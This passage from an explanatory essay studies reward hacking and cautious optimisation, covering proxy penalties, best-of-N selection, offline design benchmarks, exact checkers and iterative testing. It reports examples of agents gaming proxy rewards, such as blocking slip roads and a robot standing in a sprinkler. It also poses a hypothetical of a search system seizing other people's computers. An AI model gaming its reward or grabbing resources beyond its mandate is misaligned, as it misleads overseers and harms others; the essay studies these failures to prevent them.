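For any correlation below 1, Laidlaw and colleagues also construct a case in which a better policy exists but the formula can't guarantee any improvement. Designers also have to estimate the correlation. Suppose the proxy matches the true reward exactly, except that one visited situation in a million is a disaster costing a million standard deviations of the proxy. The true correlation is only about 0.001, but a tester who samples 10,000 situations has a 99 per cent chance of missing the disaster and estimating a correlation of 1, which would make the recommended penalty zero. A quantilizer with a fixed q would at least limit how much more likely the disaster became.

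### Five environments

Laidlaw and colleagues tested these penalties in five environments:

- In a traffic simulation, the proxy was average speed and the true aim was short journeys. An agent controlling a few cars blocked the slip roads, so motorway traffic moved freely while other drivers waited indefinitely.
- In a pandemic simulation, the proxy for choosing lockdown rules left out their political cost.
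- In a diabetes simulation, the proxy for giving insulin put its price ahead of the patient's health.
- For a chatbot, a small reward model was the proxy and a larger one stood in for the truth.
- In a simple grid world, a robot could water tomatoes or stand in a sprinkler, where every tomato appeared watered.

The table shows the median true reward from five training runs. Higher scores are better, so negative scores are better when they are closer to zero. "Visits" means the penalty covered both situations and actions. The traffic and diabetes scores are in thousands.

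| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Diabetes | Chatbot | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| χ² penalty on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| KL penalty on visits | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – | 6.86 |
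| χ² penalty on visits | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – | 8.54 |

Every penalty prevented the collapse that occurred without one. In the diabetes simulation, policies trained with penalties on actions did no better than the base policy, while those trained with penalties on visits recovered most of the possible gain. Whether the penalty applied to actions or visits generally mattered more than whether it used KL or χ². For the chatbot, penalising actions is equivalent to penalising visits, because each prompt leads to a single reply.

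These scores are somewhat optimistic, because each one uses the penalty strength that gave the best result, and a designer who can't measure the true reward couldn't choose the strength this way. However, the χ² penalties and the penalties on visits also worked across a wider range of strengths. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) extends the same framework with robust optimisation, which prepares for unfavourable possibilities instead of relying on one estimate.

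The method also depends on a second network, because nobody can calculate visit frequencies exactly in a large environment. This network learns to distinguish the new policy's visits from the base policy's, and its output determines the penalty. The agent could in principle exploit the network's mistakes, as attackers do with image detectors. The researchers retrain the network on fresh behaviour throughout training, which may correct those mistakes.

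### Choosing cautiously among replies

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, study the same problem for a system that chooses among a language model's replies without retraining the model. They measure the reward model's typical error, ε, on ordinary replies. They also measure *coverage*, C, which is lower when the original model already gives good replies fairly often. Leaving out constants and logarithms, their limit on how far best-of-N falls short of a good policy is:

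C/N + ε × √N

Here rewards lie between 0 and 1. The first term falls as N grows, because a larger sample is more likely to include a good reply. The second rises because best-of-N can make any reply up to N times as likely, which can multiply the average squared error by up to N. With C = 10 and ε = 0.01, the sum is about 0.20 at N = 100, 0.33 at N = 1,000 and 1.0 at N = 10,000. Huang and colleagues prove that the loss does grow this way in some cases.

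Their alternative, *inference-time pessimism*, chooses replies with the following probabilities:

new probability = reference probability × max(0, (score − λ)/β)

The method never gives a reply that scores below the cutoff λ. Above the cutoff, it boosts a reply's probability in proportion to how far the score exceeds λ, rather than exponentially as a KL penalty does. With β = 0.1 and scores between 0 and 1, it can make a reply at most about ten times as likely as it was before. The method is the exact solution for a χ² penalty. With β set correctly, its possible shortfall is about ε × √C, or 0.03 in the example, and drawing more replies doesn't weaken this guarantee. No method can guarantee a substantially smaller shortfall in general.

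The advantage was smaller in experiments. Huang and colleagues tested both methods on school mathematics, harder mathematics, and a mix of mathematics and chemistry questions, using four reward models. With Phi-3-Mini as the language model and up to 8,192 replies, pessimism had the higher average in eight of 12 comparisons, but many of the differences could have been due to chance. The difference was clearest on school mathematics with the smallest reward model, where best-of-N reduced accuracy by 5.6 per cent and pessimism raised it by 0.9 per cent. The questions had right or wrong answers, and the theory predicts that a well-tuned best-of-N does nearly as well as pessimism on such questions.

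This supports limiting the search even after a conservative concept has drawn a narrow boundary. If the boundary wrongly includes a few dangerous objects, a rule that caps how much more likely the search can make each object will pick them less often than a rule that always picks the highest scorer. The experiments had no such boundary, so they don't show how much protection combining the two methods would give.

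### What a direct test would involve

None of these studies trained a conservative concept and then searched inside it. Researchers could use Taylor and colleagues' screwdriver example to do so. They could train several learners on the same few thousand designs for working screwdrivers, all of ordinary size and free of a particular hidden fault, such as brittle metal. One learner would choose the simplest concept that fits, another would apply the size principle, and a third would accept only designs that satisfy all of many different hypotheses. A search would then look for the cheapest design that each learner accepts, comparing ten designs at first and eventually millions. A physical simulation not used to train any of the learners would test whether each chosen design could turn a screw without breaking.

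The most informative result would be how the share of winners that work changes as the search gets stronger. If conservative concepts work as Yudkowsky hoped, that share should stay high for the second and third learners but fall for the first. If it falls for all three, narrow boundaries only delay the failure. The researchers would also need to record how many ordinary new screwdrivers each learner accepts, since a learner that rejects everything never accepts a bad one.

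Two variations would help explain a failure. The first would remove the type of metal from the learners' descriptions, to show how much depends on having the right features. The second would let the search see how each change to a design affects a learner's output, rather than only whether the design passes, to show whether the boundary withstands the kind of attack that defeated the image detectors. The simulation would also need checking, because a strong search could exploit its errors as easily as one exploited the errors in the physicists' model of carbon.

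## Disputed point: how much useful work caution allows

People want powerful search because it finds things they would not have thought of. Marklund and colleagues describe the dilemma this creates. A designer can reward an agent for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it, but rewarding outcomes also gives a capable agent a reason to use extreme strategies. Training the agent to imitate people avoids this, but loses much of the benefit of search. A boundary around familiar cases has the same drawback, because it may exclude the cure as well as disastrous strategies.

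Engineering design offers controlled evidence on this trade-off. Engineers often have records of how well past designs, such as proteins, materials or robot bodies, performed when measured. Testing a new design is slow and expensive, so they train a model on these records to predict performance, use it to search for a better design, and test only what the search returns. This is called *offline model-based optimisation*. The final test shows how much a cautious search gained and how much it missed.

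### Searching a model of known designs

The simplest search is *gradient ascent*. It computes which small change to a design would raise the predicted performance fastest, makes that change, and repeats.

Suppose a robot's speed depends on its leg length x, and the true speed is 10x − x², so the best length is 5. Engineers have tested only lengths from 0 to 3, and the straight line that best fits their results is 7x + 1.5. Within the tested range, the line is off by at most 1.5.

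| Leg length | Predicted speed | True speed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (longest tested) | 22.5 | 21 |
| 5 | 36.5 | 25 |
| 10 | 71.5 | 0 |

Gradient ascent on the line never stops, because longer legs always have a higher predicted speed. A search that can't leave the tested range gets a speed of 21 and misses the best design. A search that goes a little beyond that range does better than both, but the model doesn't show where to stop.

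Real designs have many more dimensions. Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021) point out in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization* that workable designs often occupy only a thin region of the design space, so a search that follows the model's errors easily leaves that region. In their experiments, plain gradient ascent could find good designs if someone hand-picked the right number of steps, but further steps soon made the designs worse.

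Making the model more accurate on average may not help. *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews proofs of this for several kinds of problem. In one, every function takes values between 0 and 1, can be predicted accurately on average from samples, and is easy to minimise when fully known. Yet no algorithm working from a feasible number of samples can guarantee a value much less than 0.5 above the minimum, because the samples almost never reveal the details that determine where the minimum is.

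Qian and colleagues prove that, for some problems, the model only needs to be accurate along the path the search takes. Suppose the function is convex (bowl-shaped), the model's slope is wrong by at most ζ at every point the search visits, and no two designs are further apart than D. With enough steps, the search then gets within about ζ × D of the best value. But nobody knows the search's path before training the model.

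### Two ways to stay near the data

Trabucco and colleagues' *conservative objective models* lower the model's predictions where a search is likely to exploit them. During training, the program repeatedly starts from known designs and runs 50 steps of gradient ascent on the current model. It then adjusts the model to reduce:

½ × (average squared error on known designs) + α × (average prediction on designs the search reached − average prediction on known designs)

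The first term keeps the model accurate on the data. The second lowers its predictions for the designs the search reached and raises them for known designs, which stops the predictions from becoming too low for every design. The final search starts from the best known design and also takes 50 steps, so it mostly stays in the region where training has corrected the model.

The number α sets the degree of caution. If it is too small, the model still overestimates unfamiliar designs, and if it is too large, the search stays too close to the designs in the data. Trabucco and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions and with a large enough α, the model does not on average overestimate the designs the search reaches, though it can still overestimate individual ones.

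Brookes, Park and Listgarten (2019), in *Conditioning by adaptive sampling for robust design*, leave the predictions alone and restrict the search instead. They first train a generator to produce designs like the known ones. Their method then aims for this distribution:

new probability ∝ probability under the original generator × predicted chance of reaching the target

Suppose a strange design has a 90 per cent predicted chance of success and a familiar one has 10 per cent. If the original generator produces the strange design a million times less often than the familiar one, the method still favours the familiar one by about 111,000 to one. But if no familiar design has any chance of reaching the target, the method moves to unfamiliar ones. It does this gradually, by starting with an easy target, retraining a second generator on the more promising designs, raising the target and repeating.

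Brookes and colleagues tested this on simulated proteins, trying to make them fluoresce as brightly as possible. They trained the predictors on 5,000 sequences from the dimmest fifth of a real dataset, and used a separate model of the data to simulate true brightness. Their method found the brightest proteins. Methods that ignored the original distribution found sequences whose simulated true brightness was much lower than predicted.

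A year earlier, Brookes and Listgarten had argued the opposite in *Design by adaptive sampling* (2018). They warned that tying a search to its initial data might restrict it unnecessarily, and suggested that their method did better than its rivals because it avoided this. The 2019 paper reconciles the two positions by saying that the earlier method should be enough when the predictor is known to be unbiased. In that case, a boundary offers little protection and mainly limits what the search can find.

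Some engineers use a simpler boundary. *Physics-Structured Surrogate Modeling and Conformal Robust Multipoint Optimization for Glider Wing Design* (2025) measures how far each proposed wing is from its 20 nearest neighbours among the training designs, and rejects the wing if the distance exceeds a fixed threshold.

### What caution gained and lost

*Design-Bench* (2022), from the same researchers as conservative objective models, is a set of standard design problems on which methods can be compared directly. Each method proposes 128 designs. Scores are scaled so that 0 is the worst design in a problem's full dataset and 1 is the best. The methods usually have access to only a lower-scoring part of that dataset. The table gives Trabucco and colleagues' results for the median proposal, averaged over eight runs. Ant and D'Kitty are simulated robot bodies, and Hopper is a controller for a simulated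 robot.

| Problem | Best known design | Plain gradient ascent | Adaptive sampling | Conservative model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.565 | 0.134 | 0.384 | 0.519 |
| D'Kitty | 0.884 | 0.509 | 0.753 | 0.885 |
| Hopper | 1.000 | 0.092 | 0.015 | 0.375 |
| Superconductor | 0.399 | 0.476 | 0.111 | 0.386 |
| DNA binding | 0.439 | 0.609 | 0.428 | 0.497 |

On the three robot problems, plain gradient ascent's typical proposal was much worse than a design the engineers already had. On Ant and D'Kitty, the conservative model avoided most of this loss in performance, but its typical proposal was hardly better than the best known design. On the other two problems, plain gradient ascent did better than both cautious methods.

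The DNA result is easy to explain. The dataset contains 32,898 of the 65,536 possible DNA sequences of length eight, so the search can't go far from known cases. The superconductor result is less secure, because nobody made the materials. The "true" score came from another learned model, which may share errors with the first.

The results change if engineers can test all 128 proposals and keep the best. Adaptive sampling's best Ant design scored 0.876, although its median was 0.384. An evolutionary search with no special caution averaged 1.214 for its best Ant design, more than twice the score of the best known design. Its median proposal scored −0.045. Such a search can therefore be very useful when bad proposals are harmless and somebody tests them all before using one.

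Qian and colleagues' 2026 comparison of 25 methods also scores each method only by the best of its 128 proposals. Conservative models scored 0.916 on Ant and 0.949 on D'Kitty, both above the best known design, while plain gradient ascent scored 0.273 and 0.853. But plain gradient ascent beat adaptive sampling on superconductors and two DNA problems, and had a better average rank over all five problems (12.0 against 16.7). *Design-Bench* had already reported that simple methods did surprisingly well.

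Qian and colleagues' own method had the best average rank, 3.1. It links known designs into paths of neighbouring designs that mostly improve, and trains a generator to continue such paths. When several predictors disagree about a design, the method relies less on them to choose the next one. It beat the best known design on all five problems, which suggests that better methods can stay cautious while giving up less performance. These benchmark scores don't show how the method would perform in a laboratory.

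### When the score is exact

Strong search is most impressive where a program can check the result exactly. AlphaEvolve, a system Google DeepMind announced in 2025, uses language models to write and modify programs, runs the programs, and keeps the ones that score best. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications, one fewer than repeated use of a method Volker Strassen published in 1969 requires. Anyone can confirm this by working through the algebra, even if the procedure looks strange. A search confined to methods like the known ones might have missed it.

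Mathematical proofs written in a formal language such as Lean have the same advantage. A small program called the *kernel* checks every step, so a proof can't pass just because it is persuasive. Reddy and Karmakar cite AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that trained on millions of problems translated into Lean and reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. They argue that recent progress in AI reasoning has been concentrated in fields where results can be checked easily and reliably in this way.

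A sound kernel guarantees that the proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement means what its author intended. If a translation into Lean accidentally leaves out a condition, the system may prove something trivial. Similarly, the design for the lens more than 20 metres thick met its specification exactly. The score also covers only the finished product. A system told to find a proof could take over other people's computers to speed up its search, and the kernel would still accept the proof.

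Reddy and Karmakar also point out that nobody knows how to turn a claim such as "this drug target is promising" into a statement a kernel can check, and that insisting on formal arguments may exclude good ideas that people can't yet express formally. Exact checkers therefore allow strong search in part of mathematics and programming, but many of the goals people most want help with have no exact checker.

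### Small steps with new tests

Without an exact checker, engineers can still move the boundary outwards gradually. In the robot example, they could first build a leg of length 4. The model predicts a speed of 29.5, but the test gives 24, which shows that the curve is flattening. Tests at lengths 5 and 6 give speeds of 25 and 24, so they stop and keep the robot with leg length 5. They have found the best design in three tests, none of which went badly.

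Small steps can also cover a large distance. If each round lets the search go 10 per cent beyond anything tested so far, seven rounds nearly double the range, and 49 rounds multiply it by more than 100. Biologists already work in a similar way in *directed evolution*, where they randomly change a protein, measure the results, and repeat the process with the best variants.

Reddy and Karmakar tested retraining between steps in their small programming problem. In each of ten rounds, a learned verifier picked 32 programs out of 512. The researchers ran those programs and added the results to the verifier's training data. This gave better results than using a fixed verifier. The share of correct outputs from the fixed verifier's picks fell from 15.4 to 12.5 per cent over the ten rounds.

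Researchers disagree about which designs to test. Reddy and Karmakar found that testing programs chosen by the search used labels about ten times as efficiently as testing random ones. Ma and Zhao (2026), in *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?*, found the reverse. In one of their simulated problems, testing the designs the model rated highest took 1,800 labels to reach a reliability standard that evenly spread tests reached with 600. In another, the search kept returning to a region that only looked good and collected no data on the real optimum. Testing the top-rated designs corrects the model's overestimates but can't reveal good designs that it underrates. A sensible approach would probably test some top-rated designs and some spread evenly across the range.

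Gradual widening has limits that better sampling won't remove. If legs of lengths 7 to 11 were useless and a leg of length 12 were excellent, small steps would never reach 12. A small change can also have a large effect, as when a trace of toxin makes an ordinary burrito deadly. A failed test must do little harm, and results must come soon enough to inform the next step, so the method wouldn't work for a drug that causes harm only after ten years. When people's answers serve as the labels, a capable system may learn to influence those answers, as Byrnes warned.

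### Proposing freely, accepting cautiously

Another option is to leave the search unrestricted and be strict about which designs people accept. In Ma and Zhao's precise version of this rule, predictions may guide the search in any way, but only real tests count as evidence that a design is good. They prove that errors in the model can then waste tests but can't make a bad design pass, except with a small probability that the designer chooses. If predictions count as measurements, the model's errors can be taken as evidence that it is right. In their example, the worse of two designs passes without a single real test.

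Testing the search's own picks also takes far fewer tests than testing random designs. Suppose a model picks the best of 100 candidates, and engineers want at most 1 per cent of its picks to be seriously overrated. If the model overrates just one candidate in 10,000 but picks that candidate whenever it appears, about 1 per cent of its picks will be overrated. To be 95 per cent confident of meeting the limit, engineers would therefore need about 30,000 random tests without a failure, but only about 300 if they tested the model's actual picks.

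Models trained with a cautious method still need these tests. Ma and Zhao trained two models with the same method, which was designed to make predictions err on the low side. When the models chose from 100 candidates, one overestimated its chosen candidate by more than the allowed margin 30 per cent of the time, while the other did not have this problem.

This approach can preserve most of the benefit of search. Ma and Zhao looked for designs in the top 1 per cent of a benchmark of 15,625 neural-network designs. Random testing needs about 100 tests to find each one. Using a model to screen 100 candidates and testing only the one it ranked highest reduced this to about four tests. Even including the work of training and checking the model, random testing would take 14 times as much work to find 100 good designs. But every design in the benchmark was harmless to test, and the top 1 per cent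 of known designs is a modest target compared with a new discovery.

People can review unusual proposals when a full test is too dangerous or expensive, much as Yudkowsky suggested with flagging. Ma and Zhao recount a case from materials science in which an automated laboratory, guided by a model's rankings of millions of possible crystals, reported making dozens of new compounds within weeks. Independent experts re-examined the evidence and concluded that most were misidentified or already known. The review worked, but only after the claims were public, and it relied on physical evidence from compounds the laboratory had already made, which a reviewer with only a plan to read would not have.

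### Losing to a less cautious rival

Caution may also be hard to sustain under competition. If one company's agents stop to run tests and ask questions while another's simply act, customers may prefer the second company, and the first company's safeguards would then protect very few people.

The best reply is that caution often improves results as well as safety. On Ant, the careless search usually produced robots far worse than one the engineers already had. In another of Ma and Zhao's experiments, a search that relied on a biased model without testing predicted a score of 0.43 but achieved 0.34. A search that tested its picks and used a better model reached its target in 94 tests, while random search needed 204. Marklund and colleagues' "Goldilocks' Law" also implies that limited optimisation can still do useful work. The fixed effort of checking matters less as a project grows. In Ma and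 Zhao's screening experiment, the overall saving rose from sixfold for 25 designs to 23-fold for 1,000.

This reply works when mistakes quickly harm whoever made them. It is much weaker when the harm falls on other people, as in the trading example, where the plan that crashed a market was also the most profitable for the trader. A company can also profit from an inflated claim before anyone checks it.

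Competition can also reward luck. Suppose 20 companies each take a gamble that usually fails but has a 10 per cent chance of spectacular success. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 88 per cent, so the market leader will probably be a company that gambled, even if gambling makes the average company worse off. Rivals who copy the leader will then copy the gamble. A cautious company can't solve this by improving its own methods, so caution in such markets is likely to last only if competitors have to follow the same rules.
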